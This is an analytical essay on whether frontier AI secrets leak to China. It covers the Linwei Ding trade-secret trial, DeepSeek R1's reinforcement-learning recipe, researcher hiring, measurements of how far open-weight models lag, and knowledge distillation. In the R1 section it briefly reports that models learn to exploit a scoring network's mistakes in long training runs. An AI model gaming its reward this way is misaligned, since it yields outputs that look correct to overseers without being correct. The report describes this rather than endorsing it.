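Aschenbrenner cited the March 2024 arrest of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, as evidence that secrets were leaking. Prosecutors accused Ding of taking the company's AI technology for Chinese firms. A jury has since found Ding guilty of both theft and espionage, but a judge threw out the espionage verdict. Theft and espionage are separate offences, and what the case can show about China depends on the difference between them.

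### Two offences in one Act

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both offences: economic espionage (section 1831) and theft of trade secrets (section 1832). Both sections cover stealing a secret, copying or uploading it without permission, and receiving it knowing it was stolen, as well as attempts and conspiracies to do so. They differ mainly in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's intent. The table draws on the statute as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Economic espionage* (2021) and on the summary of section 1832 in the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

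| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary the thief has in mind | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The thief must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner |
| Link to trade | No proof needed | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
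| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

Section 1831 is easier to prove in some respects, since prosecutors don't have to show an economic motive or an injured owner. The hard part is proving the link to a foreign government. A "foreign instrumentality" can be a company, but only one that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, according to *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Someone who steals a training method for a private Chinese AI company has committed trade secret theft. It becomes economic espionage only if the Chinese government has one of those ties to the company, or if the thief intended or knew that the government would benefit in some other way.

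One person acting alone can, in principle, commit economic espionage, because prosecutors do not have to show that a spy agency was involved. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, and the appeals court's notes on its model jury instruction do associate the offence with government-sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity. Judge Vince Chhabria refused. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that he held that the text of section 1831 requires no contact with a government and that a thief can be guilty without handing the secrets over. He also read "benefit" to include reputational, strategic and tactical benefits.

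Both offences also depend on the information being a trade secret, and the law protects only information that its owner took reasonable measures to keep secret. If some labs were as careless in 2024 as Aschenbrenner described, they may have had trouble proving that anyone had stolen a secret from them. Prosecutors can partly avoid this problem by charging attempt or conspiracy, because the defendant then only has to have reasonably believed that the information was a trade secret.

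### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in the data centres where the company trains AI models. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of what he did at Google. It is the prosecution's version, but the jury accepted the central facts about the copying.

On 21 May 2022 Ding began copying material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop. He converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Google had software that logged certain transfers out of its network, but copying the material into Apple Notes first helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023, when he stopped, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

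About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails about a job from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company that planned to make software to speed up machine learning. Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China and helped Rongshu court investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds start-ups, later agreed to invest in Zhisuan in return for a 7 per cent stake. Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that referred to experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

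Google had its first chance to stop Ding on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. The company noticed within a week. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator did not learn about the earlier uploads. Six days after signing the statement, Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and he resigned on 26 December.

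Google discovered the larger theft three days later, because it heard that Ding had presented himself as the head of Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his past network activity and found the previous year's uploads. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on days he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March on four counts of theft.

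Ding copied files for almost a year, and Google didn't find out until 19 months after the first upload. Its monitoring caught the December upload, but Google found the main theft only after he promoted his company in public.

### What he took

In February 2025 prosecutors replaced the four counts with fourteen. They divided the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of espionage for each, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

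The first category was specifications for the four main parts of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the AI chip Google designs for itself. The second was documents about how TPU chips and the machines built around them work and perform. The third was the design of the software that manages those chips and divides work among them. The charges also covered Google's systems of graphics chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer, and a custom network card called SmartNIC.

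Most of this is not an algorithmic insight in RAND's sense, though some of the coordinating software probably is. The prosecution's general description of the secrets covers hardware and the software that runs it, but doesn't mention model weights or methods for choosing data, designing a model or training one to reason. Ding took plans for part of the computing infrastructure, not the methods for building AGI that Aschenbrenner was worried about.

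Those plans could still have been valuable. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). That assessment came from the government's expert witnesses.

### The trial

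The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. Ding's lawyers did not seriously dispute that he had copied the documents. One of them told the jurors in her opening statement that they were not there to decide whether he was a bad employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable care to protect them. It said that many of the 105 documents prosecutors called trade secrets were open to more than 160,000 employees and contractors, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that some contained information already public in patents.

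According to the indictment, however, Google limited access to employees whose jobs involved the material. The guilty verdict implies that the jury thought Google's precautions were reasonable, but it does not establish how many people could open the files. If the defence's number was even roughly right, far more people had access than the few dozen Aschenbrenner had in mind.

The defence also denied that Ding had meant to benefit his company or China. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, said in closing, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction anywhere on AI-related economic espionage charges (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*),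 but it stood for less than seven months.

### Why the espionage counts fell

Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges from early on. At a hearing in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial, because a Zhisuan memo described plans to market its services to public universities and local governments, and stealing the secrets to serve such customers could support the charges. But he called it "dubious" that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state rather than take advantage of an opportunity it was offering.

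After the verdict, the economic espionage charges faced a problem of timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. Theft is economic espionage only if the thief intends at the time to benefit a foreign government, and the evidence of that intention came later. In November 2023 Ding circulated slides citing national AI policies. In December he prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power. The Zhisuan memo also dates from December. At a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

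The prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with the state as early as May 2022, so the later evidence revealed a purpose he had held all along. They also argued that the crime had continued into December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer, and that by then he was plainly looking for government business. Chhabria replied that the theft was already complete in April, and that the prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the December download as a theft. Fondo said the prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

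On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts. He wrote that there was no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone who did. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he concluded that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

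Prosecutors could have proved espionage by showing that Ding knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government. They did not have to prove that he was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the result to their failure to do so. Chhabria found that no reasonable jury could have been sure even that Ding knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government. His ruling concerns what the prosecution proved about a particular period, and some of the espionage counts might have survived if prosecutors had built them around the December download.

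### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than one year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000 but otherwise agrees. Ding had faced a maximum of ten years on each of the seven counts. By comparison, a judge in Los Angeles sentenced another engineer, Chenguang Gong, to 46 months after he pleaded guilty to a single count of trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department, Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, and the secrets included technology for detecting missile launches.

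The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing against his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The US government has meanwhile punished Ding's Chinese backers without going through a court. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which the government had first applied that February, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) does not list Rongshu, which had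 offered Ding a job, among the sanctioned entities.

The State Department can impose sanctions of this kind without showing that the Chinese government was meant to benefit. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in a significant theft of trade secrets or benefited from one, but did not specify which. If the defence was right that Ding never used the files, Zhisuan may have gained little beyond a sales pitch. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. Neither government published new evidence about what happened to the files.

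### What the case adds to the 2024 argument

Ding's case is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's third premise, that an ordinary thief could get past a lab's security. Google is larger and more experienced in security than the other frontier labs, and it had guards, badge readers, logs, automatic alerts and restrictions on staff who travelled to China. Ding got past all this with a program that came with his laptop. In RAND's terms, he was an OC3-class insider, with permission to read what he took and no special hacking skill.

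Ding's theft is much weaker evidence for the fourth premise, that breakthroughs on the path to AGI would leak to China. The files he copied did not contain breakthroughs of that kind, and the court record does not show that they reached anyone in China who could use them. He had also finished nearly all of his copying more than a year before *Situational Awareness* came out, so the theft cannot count as fulfilling its prediction.

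The case also reveals little about the Chinese state's demand for American secrets, since nobody in the government appears to have asked Ding for anything. He took the files, looked for a way to profit from them, and found that Chinese policy offered money and customers to people with his background. Technology can reach China this way, and it is harder to deter than a spy ring because nobody has to direct it and the prospect of public contracts may be enough to motivate it.

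### A case in which the state did ask

*United States v. Pangang Group* is the best-known American prosecution with stronger claims of state direction. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials decided in the early 1990s that the country needed a better way to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment in many everyday products, and that they enlisted a California engineer, Walter Liew, to get the method from the American company DuPont. Liew recruited DuPont employees and, according to the indictment, sold the technology to companies in the state-owned Pangang group under contracts worth about $28 million. A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years. Unlike the Ding case, this one had a beneficiary, a request and payments.

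Even so, the government never finished the case against the companies. It charged them in 2012, and they spent years arguing that it had not properly served them with a summons and that they shared the Chinese state's immunity from prosecution. The appeals court rejected the immunity arguments in 2021 and 2025, and the trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped all the charges permanently and gave no reason, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts. The case had been the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the Act. Its dismissal suggests that a criminal trial is a poor way to hold a foreign state's companies to account for a theft, though it does not establish that these companies were innocent.

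Other recent cases involving AI companies have less to do with Chinese espionage. xAI's suit against the engineer who left for OpenAI involved no foreign state. The Next Web noted that enforcement has been most active over hardware. Prosecutors in Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. Those cases concern finished hardware, which gives the buyer more compute but doesn't reveal how an American lab trains its models.

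### What court cases can measure

A conviction establishes that a particular theft happened, to a standard of proof that anonymous interviews and intelligence assessments rarely meet, and it shows in detail how the theft was done. But convictions can't provide an estimate of how much theft there is, because a case ends in one only if the victim notices the theft, reports it, and finds prosecutors willing and able to prove it. Nobody knows what share of thefts gets through each of these steps. If victims noticed a quarter of thefts and reported half of those, and prosecutors won convictions in half of the reported cases, there would be 16 thefts for every conviction. If the share were three-quarters at each step, there would be between two and three.

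The thieves who reach court are also unusual. Ding stored the files on his employer's own cloud service, pitched his company at a public event and had a colleague scan his badge in front of a camera. His carelessness even helped him on the more serious charge. Adams and Brown (2026) observed in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. An espionage conviction therefore requires a defendant organised enough to have a clear arrangement with a state but careless enough to leave evidence of it. A trained agent would try to leave none, and a researcher who memorised a few lines about a training method would leave no record of uploads like the one on which the case against Ding rested.

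Victims have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI did not tell the FBI or the public about its 2023 breach. A trial can embarrass a company in front of customers and investors, and its lawyers must argue in detail about secrets it would rather not discuss. In Google's case, the defence told a jury that the company's own staff did not understand its confidentiality labels.

Courts are also least likely to try the thieves who most worry national security officials. A hacker who works for a Chinese agency from an office in China is unlikely ever to stand trial in California. But prosecutors also choose where to look. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative gave priority to Chinese economic espionage, and Chhabria's remark about other countries suggests that nationality may still influence which cases the department brings. The court record may thus understate theft by the Chinese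 state and overstate the share of ordinary thieves who have links to China.

Finally, prosecutions are slow. Ding was arrested almost 22 months after his first upload, and the verdict came 44 months after that upload. If someone started stealing training methods from an American lab in June 2025, when the period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast began, and the case moved at the same pace, the arrest would come in the spring of 2027 and the verdict in early 2029.

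## How ideas reach China without theft

Another way to look for leaks is to follow a single technique. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner put reinforcement learning first among the likely breakthroughs and thought the United States still had a chance to keep it from China. Three months later, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, with its weights and a description of how it was trained. The development of these models is the best available test of Aschenbrenner's fourth premise, that key breakthroughs would leak, and his fifth, that China would be stuck without them.

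### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from V3-Base, a large model trained only to predict text. They first made a version called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples.

At each training step, R1-Zero received 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and programming and wrote 16 attempts at each, setting out its reasoning before its answer. Fixed rules then rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for using the required format. A program could check the answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the model's code on test cases. The researchers did not use a second neural network to score the attempts, because they had found that in long training runs a model learns to exploit the scoring network's mistakes.

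The scores then changed the model through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the *G* attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions the model can solve only some of the time.

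Large updates can ruin a model, and GRPO limits them in two ways. It maximises the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function stops the model from gaining by moving this ratio further than ε from 1. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. PPO, an older method, normally needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

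Over 10,400 training steps and more than five million attempts, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its own work without being shown how.

R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. To make R1, the researchers first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a small reward for keeping to one language. They collected the best answers it produced, added material such as writing tasks, and trained the model on the mixture. This came to about 800,000 samples, according to a revised version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A second round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that people would find helpful and harmless. R1 scored 79.8 per cent in the same competition, barely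 more than R1-Zero, so most of its mathematical ability came from the first and simplest procedure. A researcher could explain that procedure in much less than the hour that Aschenbrenner thought an AI recipe would take.

### Where the data came from

DeepSeek later expanded the paper, and *Nature* published it in September 2025. There, Guo and colleagues wrote that they had trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text written by models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had seen many examples of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

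DeepSeek benefits if people believe this account, and outsiders cannot inspect the data. The statement also covers only V3-Base, and R1 was trained on further material in its later stages. But if the statement is accurate, R1-Zero did not learn to reason by copying o1, whose full reasoning OpenAI hid from users.

### Four explanations for a quick match

DeepSeek could have matched o1 so quickly in at least four ways, leaving aside distillation, which OpenAI alleged.

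| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | OpenAI's unpublished settings, code or mistakes in DeepSeek's work, or records of an intrusion | No such evidence about o1 |
| Independent discovery | Earlier dated work that leads up to the method, and similar results from groups without access to OpenAI | DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, and at least two other groups published related methods by January 2025 |
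| Hints in papers and products | A change of direction soon after OpenAI's announcement | DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 69 days after o1-preview |
| People changing jobs | Someone who knew how OpenAI trained o1 joined DeepSeek before it trained R1 | No known case |

The evidence is strongest for independent discovery. DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning seven months before o1 came out and four months before *Situational Awareness*. The R1 paper credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing the rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding only the outcome was enough to produce long reasoning. The January 2025 version also describes two approaches that failed, one that scored each step of the reasoning and another that searched through a tree of possible steps. A company that already had OpenAI's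 recipe would have had less reason to try them.

Other groups were developing similar methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published a method of training with verifiable rewards in November 2024. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He was judging from DeepSeek's paper and could not know what had happened inside DeepSeek. But his remark did not serve OpenAI's interests, because OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of copying its models that same week.

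The public hints probably helped too. OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model did better with more of this training and with more time to think. It also published several complete examples of the model's reasoning. Sixty-nine days is very little time to invent a method, build the software and train a large model, so DeepSeek had probably begun before the announcement. It may then have put more people and chips on the project once it knew the method would work.

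None of this rules out theft. A hacker read OpenAI's internal research discussions in early 2023, and a stolen hint could have prompted some of DeepSeek's early work. But this history explains the result fairly well without theft.

R1 therefore counts heavily against the strong form of the fifth premise. Unless DeepSeek stole the idea, a Chinese company got past the data wall largely through its own work and public information. R1 also complicates the fourth premise. By the start of the period Aschenbrenner's forecast covered, anyone could read a Chinese account of the breakthrough he had thought most likely, and only later refinements were still secret.

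### What a release gives away

A product's release can reveal that a method works, which can save a rival a lot of time. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which will succeed, and needs three months to test each. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will take 16.5 months on average to find the right one. If a competitor's product reveals which idea works, the lab needs only three months. A real lab would test several ideas at once and so save less time, but it would still avoid using chips and staff on the failures.

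Aschenbrenner's own example shows when secrecy works. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a nuclear reactor, and he reluctantly kept the result to himself. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite a few months later and got it wrong. With no published figure to correct the error, the German project chose heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Fermi's result could stay secret because nobody was selling a reactor, whereas OpenAI offered o1-preview to paying customers on the day it announced the model.

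Better internal security can protect the details of a method, but it can protect the basic idea only until the product comes out. To hide the idea for longer, a lab would have to hold back the product and give up the revenue that pays for its research. Aschenbrenner's proposal to vet a few dozen people could therefore have delayed DeepSeek by some months at most, if DeepSeek needed the hint at all.

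### Hiring

Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who knew all the secrets. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model, offering a very senior rank and a direct line to its chief technology officer in America. That story is hearsay, but senior researchers have since moved to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead basic research for ByteDance's AI models. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist. Yao had worked at OpenAI on agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer).

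Neither move can explain R1, because it came out before either man started his new job. DeepSeek relied mainly on people trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, so some American training reached DeepSeek, long before there were any reasoning models to copy.

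The largest known offers to AI researchers came from an American company, Meta. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who moves between American labs takes the same knowledge as one who moves to Beijing, and that knowledge can spread again from the new employer.

California law makes such moves easy. Since 1872 it has voided nearly all contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so a researcher can resign from OpenAI one day and start at a Chinese company's California office the next. Confidentiality agreements still apply, and the former employer can sue over stolen trade secrets, but it would struggle to prove that a researcher had used a remembered detail and has no claim over general skill. Chinese employers, by contrast, can bar senior staff from joining a competitor for up to two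 years if they pay them for it.

A researcher's knowledge may also spread beyond the company that hires them. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, points to a 2017 Chinese law that requires all organisations and citizens to assist the country's intelligence work. The law entitles the state to ask for a researcher's help, but it is not evidence that the state has questioned anyone hired from an American lab.

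China has also tried to keep its own researchers from talking. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, the Chinese government also thinks its companies have secrets worth protecting. But the travel restrictions also hurt China, because researchers who can't attend American conferences miss the loose talk that Aschenbrenner complained about.

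### What China publishes

Aschenbrenner joked that the labs were sharing their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. Chinese companies have since shared many of their own advances publicly. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced models, and anyone can download the weights they release. Many of the models also come with papers explaining how the developers made them.

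American developers use Chinese methods and models. Nvidia used DeepSeek's GRPO to train one of its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025, and the Allen Institute built on it for Olmo 3. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2, a model it had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The closed labs may well use Chinese methods too, but since they no longer publish their own, outsiders can't tell.

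Publication also helps Chinese companies catch up with one another. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found a growing number of Chinese companies working at the country's frontier. A well-placed spy might have been a natural explanation if only one company had been doing well, but spying isn't needed to explain the progress of several companies that read each other's papers.

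Moonshot attributes the progress of its Kimi K3 to its own designs. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026) lists four of them, including a new rule for adjusting weights and a new form of attention, and argues that Moonshot could not have got them by copying another model's answers. That may be true, but a company can design a better network and still get some of its training data from a competitor.

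### How far behind Chinese models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparisons between open and closed models also give a rough measure of China's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and on that date the lag was 52 days.

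When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it instead estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. This method puts results from tests of different difficulty on one scale, which CAISI used to compare the best American and Chinese models over time.

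Other measurements cover hacking, the area in which governments worry most about models that anyone can download. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, matched each open model to the earlier closed model with the most similar results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that Epoch AI compiles from several hacking tests.

| Who measured, and when | Ability tested | Model | Lag |
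|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some private ones. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, with 97 per cent against 100 in one competition, but scored 44 per cent against 78 on a private programming test. CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export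 controls on chips. But the forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

The lag is also longer for long tasks. On 70 narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 was closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In simulated networks, which require a long attack, it was closer to one released about seven months earlier. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

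### Why a small gap is not evidence of a leak

Among companies that nobody suspects of espionage, some have come close to the frontier and others have stayed well behind it. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, compared with 130 days for R1. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026, though Amazon has plenty of chips and can hire from the leading labs. These lags reflect money, talent, priorities and release dates as well as access to secrets. The lags are also measured only between released models, and an American lab may have had a much better model in private.

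If leaks were keeping China close, the gap should have widened after OpenAI locked down its research in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three, but AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. Neither figure is much evidence about leaks, because other labs tightened their security less visibly and many other things changed over the same period.

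The gap between American and Chinese models gives some indication of how good Chinese methods are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Suppose a leading Chinese lab trains with a third of an American lab's compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. An eight-month lag is then a 4.6-fold shortfall in effective compute. The difference in compute accounts for a factor of three, so Chinese methods would be about 1.5 times less efficient. With a three-month lag, the shortfall is only 1.8-fold, so Chinese methods would have to be about 1.7 times more efficient.

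This is a rough estimate, and distillation could make Chinese methods look better than they are. But neither result is close to the American lead of 10 to 100 times that Aschenbrenner expected if the labs kept their secrets. Either the labs never built such a lead, or they have not yet released the models that would show it, or Chinese companies have somehow obtained most of the same knowledge.

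## Distillation: what a model's answers give away

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Frontier labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a model that it can access only as a customer, though this usually breaches the terms of service. Vetting staff and locking up research files do not prevent this, because the lab sells the outputs to its customers.

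### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough for everyday use. They saw that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. For a photograph of a BMW, an image classifier may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but still many times the probability it gives "carrot". A plain label such as "car" omits these relative probabilities.

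A classifier calculates a score z_i for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The number T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 become 95, 4.7 and 0.2 per cent at a temperature of 1, but 67, 24 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 3, where the student can learn much more from the two unlikely answers. Training then minimises

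L = a × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − a) × H(y, q′)

Here p is the teacher's probabilities at the high temperature, q is the student's at the same temperature, q′ is the student's at a temperature of 1, and y is the correct label. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The weight a balances imitating the teacher against getting the right answer, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on imitation. The factor T² compensates for the high temperature, which reduces the first term's effect on the student by about the same factor.

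In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned from a larger network, which made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6 per cent of them after the researchers adjusted a single setting. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

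### When only text comes back

A customer of a frontier lab generally receives text and not the full list of probabilities behind each word. A competitor can still train on that text by treating every token as a correct label. For a prompt x and a reply y₁ … y_n, the student's loss is

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The teacher picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so this loss, averaged over enough replies, equals the cross-entropy with those probabilities. The student therefore has the same target as in the 2015 method, but it needs more examples to reach it because each token is only one draw from the distribution.

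The simplest form of text-only distillation is to send the teacher many prompts, throw away the bad answers and train the student on the rest. A competitor can learn more by also collecting reasoning traces, which show the steps between the question and the answer. Many labs hide these traces, but a customer can show the teacher a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led there.

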